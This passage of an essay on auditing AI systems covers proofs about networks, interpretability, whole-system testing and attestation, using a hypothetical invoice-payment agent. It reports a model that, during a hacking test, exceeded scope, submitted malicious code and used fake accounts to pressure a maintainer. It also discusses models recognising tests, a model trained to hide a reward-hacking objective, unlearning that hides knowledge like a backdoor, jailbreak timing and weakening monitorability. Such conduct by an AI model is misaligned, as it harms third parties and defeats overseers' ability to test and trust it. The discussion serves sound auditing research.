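Ordinary classifiers get well over 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 images right, so the provable ones are considerably less accurate. With changes of two steps, the wide network was slightly more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier proved less about it and timed out twice as often.

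Claims can be broader when a network has few inputs. The questions about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, cover whole ranges of flight situations because the networks have only five inputs. Other benchmarks check whether a controller keeps a machine safe from every state within given limits, or whether a larger input always produces a larger output. If the developer of the invoice agent used a small network to give each payment a fraud score, a proof of the last kind could show that raising the amount never lowers the score.

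Text is harder, because rewording a sentence isn't a small numerical change. The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, converts each sentence into 30 numbers and tests claims about a small classifier that reads them, for example to recognise medical questions. Its designers wrote many rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing all their numbers. A proof shows that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also assumes that the much larger model producing the 30 numbers works as expected.

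In this field, "local robustness" means robustness near one input. Checking it isn't local in the auditor's sense, because the verifier has to process every weight, and the work grows with the size of the network. If the verifier wrote out its proof, an auditor would at least not have to trust the verifier. Ladner and colleagues name written proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

They have good reason to want it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had Claude write it over two months. Rounding also causes problems, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while computers round them. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that satisfied the specification only approximately, so the organisers could count two tools as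 correct when one had proved a property and the other had refuted it. The organisers now test each counterexample in a fixed version of standard software, and the input must meet the specification exactly.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A proof might need fewer steps if it used knowledge of how the network works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such knowledge shortens proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and only about 8,300 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

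The networks had learned a simple method. They attend more to larger numbers and then copy whatever they attend to. On average, attention grows about 3.4-fold with each increase of 1, so if the input is 40, 41, 40, 40, the 41 gets just over half of the attention. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this knowledge to different degrees. Each strategy gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and the number of arithmetic operations serves as a measure of the proof's length:

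| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the network's division into three paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the learned method | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder treatment of sums | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because attention produces a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer for certain extreme inputs, it must also be right for the mixtures between them. To cover 12, 50, 5, 20, for instance, the proof checks inputs such as 12, 50, 12, 20 and 5, 50, 5, 20. It therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the worst order for each.

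Much smaller numbers get very little attention, so the third strategy groups them instead of checking each one, and assumes that the group does as much harm as any member could. This saves more work, but the proof now allows for combinations that never occur, so the bound gets looser.

The form of these proofs would appeal to an auditor. Each combines a calculation that produces a number from a network's weights with a general argument that, for any network of this design, the number can't exceed the network's true accuracy. The auditor checks the argument once and can then run the calculation on each new network. If the researchers have misunderstood the network, this lower bound is low but still true. Gross and colleagues also found that bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely. A developer therefore couldn't pass off a mistaken explanation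 as a good proof.

But a high average is a weak safety claim. A bound of 95.3 per cent allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a fraudster would look for those. Auditors can't close this gap for a language model by running every input, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^5000 possible emails of 1,000 tokens.

The most serious obstacle Gross and colleagues met was the build-up of small errors with no known structure. One matrix determines how much attention each number gets, and nearly all of it follows the pattern that larger numbers get more. That pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest of the matrix causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and a shorter proof would avoid multiplying them out. When the researchers simplified each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined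 in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting bound on accuracy useless.

If 100 parts of a network each add an error of up to 1 in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel and the total is typically around 10 or less. The proof has to allow for a total of 100 unless it shows why the errors cancel. Depth makes this worse, because later layers may magnify the errors of earlier ones. If each of 30 layers could double an error, the proof would have to allow for an error about a billion times the original.

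Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors cancel. If so, AI agents that write long proofs cheaply, as they did for xv6, will not remove the obstacle. The researchers suggest settling for estimates of the typical case instead of worst-case guarantees. Such an estimate could be useful for a network trained in good faith, but it would give an auditor little protection against a developer who had arranged for the errors to add up.

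### Networks trained to be sparse

Developers can also train networks that are easier to analyze part by part. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. A zero weight means a missing connection, which limits what one part of the network can affect, much as a missing reference limits what an object can affect in an object-capability program.

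To find the circuit for a simple task, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance on the task. The circuit that remained was therefore enough for the task. When they instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely. The circuits in the sparse models were roughly a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary models that predict text about equally well.

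Single weights are also easier to explain in sparse models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have individual explanations, which is not true of the ordinary models it used for comparison. The zero weights need no explanation, and together with the explained weights they make up a large share of the model.

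This is encouraging for auditors, but the evidence comes from small models and simple tasks. A unit with few direct connections can also depend on many others indirectly. If each unit takes input from only ten others, a unit can still depend on 10,000 units four layers earlier. To check a safety claim, an auditor would have to follow all those paths or prove that most of them don't matter.

Few companies would replace their best model with a sparse one, so the OpenAI researchers also trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate between its internal numbers and those of an existing ordinary model. A network that combines layers from both models still predicts text well. An auditor could then study the sparse model as a stand-in for the one in use. But two models can agree on nearly all text and still differ on the rare inputs that matter for safety.

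### Knowledge that a developer can remove

A developer may also claim that a model lacks some dangerous knowledge. Gradient routing is a training method meant to confine knowledge of a chosen subject, such as computer attacks, to one part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Ordinarily, each batch of training text can adjust any weight in the network. With gradient routing, text on the chosen subject adjusts only the part that will be deleted.

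An auditor can easily verify that the removed weights no longer contribute anything, but still has to find out whether the rest of the network learned the subject too, perhaps from unlabelled or mislabelled documents. Asking the model questions isn't enough. A stricter test is to train it briefly on the subject and see whether it learns the subject faster than a model that never saw the material.

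Results for another approach, unlearning, show why the stricter test is necessary. Unlearning methods train a finished model to forget a subject. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly available models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The models did badly on questions about it, but most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Shone and Dunlap compare how some of these methods work to a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when a particular kind of input appears.

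An auditor who only asked questions would have passed these models as safe, even though the facts could still be recovered from the weights. The result concerns forgetting after training, so it doesn't show that gradient routing fails. Still, any claim of removal should be tested by trying to recover the facts from the weights.

Removal would do little for the honesty claim in any case. Misleading the finance manager requires knowledge of what the manager believes and how a sentence will change those beliefs, and so does writing a clear note.

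### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

Sparse training and special decomposition tools both address superposition, a problem many researchers have long believed ordinary networks have. They thought that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron mixes unrelated concepts. The evidence for this looked strong in 2023, when a rater at Anthropic couldn't form any hypothesis about the typical neuron in a small language model.

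In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata split each neuron's behaviour into two halves, one for positive outputs and one for negative, and examined them separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of these halves had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

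Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures are families of related ideas that grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

In November, Goodfire followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on a related Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of those neurons' activity on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulating a neuron from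 its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues also found that some individual neurons have unrelated jobs.

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. The difference matters because a neuron can fire in unrelated contexts but add the same word in both, as the John neuron does. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

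Together these studies make it much harder to argue that nobody can read a large network's neurons. They don't yet make the reading a local check, because the amount to read still grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error within 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of non-specialised models, though only 1.4-fold in one of them. An evening note of 270 tokens from the largest Gemma 3 model would involve about 77 million neuron activations.

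AI agents can read far more neurons than people can, but the auditor would then have to decide how far to trust the agents' descriptions. Even if every neuron were readable, the connections between them would still need explaining. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the neurons are probably free of superposition but the residual stream is not. If that is right, the stream packs many concepts into overlapping patterns, so auditors would lack a clean interface between layers, where they would most want one.

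### Finding a mechanism and excluding others

Suppose auditors find a group of neurons, A, that carries out some harmful behaviour X. They have shown that A does X. A safety claim usually needs the much stronger statement that nothing else does X:

*for every input, if A is inactive, X does not happen.*

This has the form of a local claim, with A as K and the rest of the network as R. To prove it, the auditors would have to show something about the rest of the network on every possible input, but an experiment covers only the inputs they tried. OpenAI's test of removing a circuit comes closest, because it shows that the rest of the network can't do the task well on the test examples. It doesn't rule out a different mechanism that works only on unusual inputs.

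Models tend to use more than one mechanism to recall even an ordinary fact. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. If they had switched off only the most obvious neuron, the model would often still have answered correctly. Such redundancy makes it harder for an auditor to switch off a harmful behaviour.

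The figures for readable neurons also look less reassuring when auditors want to rule something out. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with a positive and a negative half, so if 2 to 4 per cent of the halves are unexplained, that is 65,000 to 130,000 halves. Auditors cannot ignore the weak activity that Tigges and colleagues switched off either, because their 2.9 per cent is an average over ordinary text, and a behaviour that appears in one document in a million would hardly change it.

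Auditors can also find a mechanism that isn't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They point out that several popular interpretability methods, even some that intervene in the network, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives. Auditors could begin by applying the developer's method to an untrained network and rejecting the method if the results look as convincing as those from the trained one.

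Cryptographic theory shows that, under standard assumptions, a dishonest developer who trains a network can plant behaviour in it that no feasible inspection would find, even with better tools.

### What this offers the honesty claim

The honesty claim is that the invoice agent never misleads its user about what it paid and why. Suppose auditors find neurons that fire when the model writes something that conflicts with the payment records it has just read. The neurons fire in every test where the auditors get the model to write a false amount. The honesty claim is local to those neurons only if they fire whenever the model writes a misleading note.

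Several kinds of misleading note would get past the auditors. The model might misread an invoice and report the wrong reason by mistake. It might list every payment correctly but put the doubtful one in the middle of a dull paragraph. It might write "the supplier confirmed its new account" based on the fraudster's email, sent in the supplier's name. None of these notes would conflict with the payment records. The auditors could look for other neurons that respond to omission or to suspicious sources, but they could not know when their list of neurons was complete.

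The neurons could still serve as an alarm. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text, choosing them by what makes them fire and what they contribute. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in models. The harness could hold any note that sets off the alarm until a person reviews it. The claim would then be that the alarm catches a certain share of misleading notes, and auditors would have to test the alarm to measure that share.

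A claim about one of a model's decisions is easier to check than a claim about all of them. If a model reads an email and then makes a payment that looks suspicious, auditors can trace which neurons contributed to the decision, then remove a sentence from the email and see whether the decision changes. This can give good evidence that hidden instructions in the email caused the payment, but little evidence about how the model will handle future emails.

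The developer can make the "why" in the honesty claim partly checkable by using the information-flow labels that systems such as FIDES and LLMbda attach to data. Beside each payment, the harness could list the emails and files that could have influenced it, without asking the model. The finance manager would see that the request to add a new account depended on a single email from outside the company, whatever reason the model gave in its note. The labels show only what could have influenced the decision, so a payment that depended on forty emails would be listed with all forty.

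## The case that auditors must test the whole system

People who want auditors to test whole systems think harm arises from a model, its tools, its users and its setting together. They therefore want auditors to study these together, mostly by running the complete system in conditions close to real use. For example, software might show a finance manager a list of forty emails beside one payment. The list may be accurate, but a busy manager will probably skip it. Whether the company then loses money depends on the manager's habits as well as the software.

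The case for testing whole systems predates language models. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that many accidents happen even though every component works as specified. In one of her examples, a computer added catalyst to a chemical reactor and controlled the flow of cooling water. Its programmers had been told that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added the catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and left the water flow low, so the reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

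The sensor's oil reading was correct, and the computer followed a rule that would have been sensible at almost any other time. Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property of the whole system that comes from how its parts interact. An engineer can determine whether a valve is reliable by studying the valve alone, but needs to know the plant to determine whether the valve is safe.

The invoice agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the developer tells the model to retry any payment that the bank has not confirmed within a minute. The bank normally confirms in seconds, but on the last day of the month it takes five minutes. The model retries, the gate allows the second payment because the supplier is on the approved list and the total is within the monthly limit, and the company pays twice. An auditor who checked the gate and the model separately would find that the gate was correct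 and the model had followed its instructions.

Leveson's remedy is closer to analysis than to testing. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, then works out how each action by a person or machine in the system could lead to one. The action might be missing when it is needed, do harm when it is taken, come too early or too late, or last too long or stop too soon. An analyst who asked about timing would find the double payment before anybody ran the agent. Testers would find it only if they thought to simulate a slow bank. So Leveson's account is a strong argument for looking at the whole system but a weaker one for relying on tests.

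### Harm that depends on context

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) similarly argues that, with few exceptions, nobody can ask a meaningful safety question about a language model without specifying where and how people will use it. Its main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click, as ordinary work emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

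A fraudster could exploit this against the company in our example by asking another model to write a polite notice that a supplier has changed banks. Real suppliers send such notices too, so no inspection of that model could show whether the notice will do harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners. They also want red teaming to change its focus: since testers already know that people can misuse any model, they should find out which new attacks a model makes possible, early enough for others to prepare. They argue that third parties should lead this work, because a developer that uses its own model to build a powerful attack may discover a danger that it cannot fix and would have to admit.

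The essay is mostly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument also applies, less strongly, to accidents and prompt injection, and they accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Cullen's position seems right to me as a matter of engineering, and agents have strengthened it since 2024.

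An agent that reads a whole mailbox has far more context than a chatbot that sees one request. It may detect that a notice about a new bank account contradicts last month's letter, but the attacker still chooses which context to reveal.

*AI Safety Is a Category Error* starts from the same premise, but its conclusion favours local checks. Its example is a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". However clever the model inside is, the system can't do much harm, because an engineer built the limit into it. Safety here is a property of the whole system, yet an auditor could confirm it by reading the few lines of code that restrict the output. The payee claim is also about the whole agent. Whole-system testing is necessary only where checking a small part of the system can't settle the claim, as with the double payment and the misleading note.

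### How much a clean record proves

Testing can find problems that the testers weren't looking for. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the testers had given it internet access. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm followed. A list of forbidden effects could easily have omitted this kind of misconduct.

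Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 11 and 35 per cent. A single such run is enough to refute the claim that the model never does this.

Clean results are much weaker evidence. The calculation that turned 10,000 clean emails into a bound of 3 in 10,000 works for any number *n* of independent trials. When the failure rate *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*pn*), so the 95 per cent upper bound has a simple form:

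e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If all 43 of UK AISI's runs had been clean, the failure rate could still have been about 7 per cent. Lower rates need far more trials, and even one failure raises the number by more than half:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
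| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

An auditor might be able to run three million trials if each one is a short email. But if each trial takes an agent an hour, a thousand copies running day and night would need about four months, and the developer may well have released another model by then.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the testers produce their three million emails by changing the names and amounts in 200 templates, and the agent handles every email from a given template the same way. They then have only 200 independent trials, and the bound is 1.5 per cent.

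Testers can do better by choosing harder cases. If they knew that the agent was a thousand times more likely to fail on their test emails than on ordinary ones, 3,000 clean trials would bound the failure rate on the test emails at one in a thousand, and so the ordinary rate at one in a million. But the factor of a thousand is hard to know, because to measure it testers would have to observe failures on ordinary emails, which would take too long.

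### Changed conditions and determined attackers

The bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Let *s* be the share of real use that the tests left out. The auditor knows nothing about failures in that share, so the overall bound is roughly

(1 − *s*) × 3/*n* + *s*.

If one email in a thousand is of a kind that the testers never tried, the upper bound on the failure rate stays above one in a thousand, even after a billion trials without a failure. To claim a rate of at most one in a million, the tests must represent all but a millionth of real use, and nobody can promise that for a mailbox open to the public.

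Real use also changes after the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or its software and people find new ways to use them. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

Changed conditions can make a system look worse as well as better. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards against hacking that it applies to its general-release models, so the 21 per cent is not an estimate for ordinary customers. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident, then tightened control of internet access and began to monitor tests as they run. A lower rate of misconduct in later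 tests could come from these changes in test conditions rather than from better models.

Attackers are a harder problem because they choose the inputs. Suppose the auditors report that at most 3 emails in 10,000 deceive the agent. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, a fraudster who sends 10,000 varied emails has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, by the same calculation that gave the auditors their bound. The fraudster can then resend the email that worked, so the effort needed to break a system is often a more useful measure than the share of attacks it resists.

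The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that the institute's testers could get round the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. This is real progress and would discourage a casual attacker, but a bank can conclude much less from it about an attacker with a month to spend, or with AI agents to do the searching.

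### Models that recognise tests

A test is also less useful if the system behaves differently because it is being tested. Bridge inspectors don't have this problem, but Yee had to design Pvote so that reviewers could rule it out. A language model may detect a test from details such as made-up company names or an unusually convenient chance to do wrong.

Anthropic tries to measure evaluation awareness by looking inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from an automated audit, and a judge scored each one. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. Cheema objects that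 Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in what direction.

Models seem to recognise tests most often in the situations that auditors worry about most. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts, and more often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a high degree of autonomy. If recognition were random, auditors could make up for it by discarding the 43 per cent of trials that it affected and running 5.3 million trials instead of 3 million. Because it seems not to be random, the remaining transcripts would contain too few of the situations that auditors most need to test.

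Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed UK AISI's July test in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

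Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models did better in the replayed scenario, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be noticing the test. Both explanations predict the same clean transcripts, so more trials of the same kind won't show which is right.

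Testers can make their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. The result dates from April and covers a limited set of scenarios. Still, it means that testers can work on the problem of models recognizing tests, although they would have to check each new model again.

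Auditors could also watch the system in real use, where there is no test for it to recognise. The Institute for Security and Technology wants more emphasis on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Companies commonly have one model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in UK AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Auditors who turn to monitoring because they distrust tests may find that it is also becoming less reliable.

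### An audit with a known answer

Auditors seldom learn what they missed. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al.) describes a 2025 audit arranged by researchers at Anthropic who already knew what there was to find. One team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model learned about supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and learned to exploit them to get high scores. The team then trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

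Four other teams, who knew nothing of the objective, investigated the model. Three could study its weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth failed, as it could only send the model messages and read its replies. The successful teams used several methods, including conversations designed to make the model reveal its objective and tools for interpreting its internal activity. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) emphasises that their success depended heavily on samples of the training data.

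One team's failure doesn't prove that outside testing can't find a hidden objective, and the teams differed in more than their access. The task may also have been easier than a real audit, because the training data included documents describing the flaws, and a search could turn up an explanation of the objective in plain words. If a model acquired a bad objective by accident, there might be no such document. Still, the auditors who succeeded had studied how the developers made the model, which is a reason not to equate an audit with running the finished product.

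### What auditors can inspect today

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly concerns particular systems | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for leading developers |
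| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risk across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Proponents of whole-system audits want auditors to see evidence that includes the model's internals, its training, the company's use of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Their reasoning resembles Leveson's. They argue that risk comes from software, hardware and management acting together, and that a model can do harm inside the company without reaching a customer.

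Some evaluators already have part of this access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR later spent longer at Anthropic, where staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked for eleven weeks from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

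METR studied how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. No local check could have produced this estimate, because it concerns the work of an entire company.

The access also let METR compare what Anthropic had published with what the company knew. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR also found that the public risk report understated the acceleration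 overall.

Readers can't retrace most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up its competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted evidence, which is better than redacting without disclosure.

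Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) of METR had argued for a higher standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" is the right word for the present work, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. On this view, auditors should investigate like scientists and produce evidence. This is a serious concern for local checking, because an auditor needs a precise claim before checking it against a small piece of code.

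The White House accord, under which six companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, gives less detail about access. According to Stan, each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by that date. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. None of these commitments specifies what the auditor may inspect, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that sees very little.

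A law that requires yearly audits, as Illinois's does from 2028, does not in itself make a system easy to audit.

As far as is public, none of these arrangements calls for developers to build systems in which outsiders can settle an important claim by checking a small part. Brundage and colleagues come closest, proposing a programme of research and trials on auditability to make the two highest assurance levels feasible and affordable. The accord's timetables for technical controls are another opportunity, since a company could choose controls that outsiders can check. Anderson's warning about adding security to a finished system also applies here.

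### After the next model arrives

Advocates of local checks have a strong reply, which is that whole-system tests must be repeated whenever the developer replaces the model, because the old results describe a system no longer in use. If supporting a claimed failure rate of one in a million takes three million clean trials, a new model every three months would require 12 million trials a year. The proof about the payment gate already covers every model, so it needs no new work.

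Testers can reuse their scripts, and if the new model is only slightly different, the old results are still some evidence of how it will behave. But nobody knows how to measure the strength of that evidence, particularly for rare failures. If a developer trains later models on the same tests, the results will look better than they should.

The reply is weaker where nobody has a proof. The payee theorem still holds when the model changes, but it never covered double payments or misleading notes, so auditors have to test for those again. A new model can also make a proof's assumptions less safe, even though the theorem remains valid. A model that is better at hacking than the last one is more likely to find a flaw in the operating system that lets it reach the bank without passing through the gate, so testers should attack the gate's surroundings with each new model.

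UK AISI, a testing body, drew a similar lesson from its own incident. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly, and it relies on controls outside the model to prevent that harm.

Developers can also turn a test result into a lasting rule. Once a trial with a slow bank has exposed the double payment, they can make the gate refuse a second payment for the same purchase order. If the order numbers come from company records that the model can't alter, auditors can read the rule once and stop testing for that failure, even if the model is later replaced.

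## The case for proving which system was tested

Customers of an AI service see only its replies, so they can't tell whether they are using the model that auditors tested. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that a provider can quietly serve a smaller model than it advertises, or one it has compressed to save money. Staff may also deploy the wrong version by mistake, or an intruder may alter the weights. As noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes, a provider's log shows that a call took place but not which weights produced the reply.

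On the fourth view, outsiders can check facts like these locally even when they can't check the model's behaviour that way. They can find out whether two files are identical without understanding either one. The fingerprint in the identity claim is a cryptographic hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. The hard part is getting a trustworthy hash from a distant machine, since a dishonest developer could send the old hash.

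### From a key in the chip to a file of weights

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's administrators can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect a test result to the replies that customers later receive:

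1. The chip's maker puts a secret key in the chip and certifies it.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software that it loads.
3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a report containing the software's hash and the public key.
4. The developer checks the report and encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
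5. The enclave hashes the weights, program and questions, runs the test, and publishes a signed report that ties the hashes to the result.
6. Later, an enclave that serves customers loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the one in the published report. It sends each reply with a signed statement that ties together the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the test result.

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals for this design. The reports must identify the model and the version of the test. The weights and questions must stay secret, partly so that the developer can't prepare the model for the questions. Anyone must be able to rebuild and inspect the enclave's software. Each session must start with empty memory, so that nothing from one customer's prompt reaches the next. Customers must be able to trace each reply to the audited model.

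The trusted computing base includes the chip, its maker's signing keys, the firmware and the enclave's software. The weights are outside it because the enclave runs the model in a sandbox, which prevents the model from altering the measurements.

The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
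|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processors, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself made the test 2.2 times as expensive. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs these models, multiplied the cost by another 21.7, making the test about 48 times as expensive overall. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold on GPUs that support enclaves.

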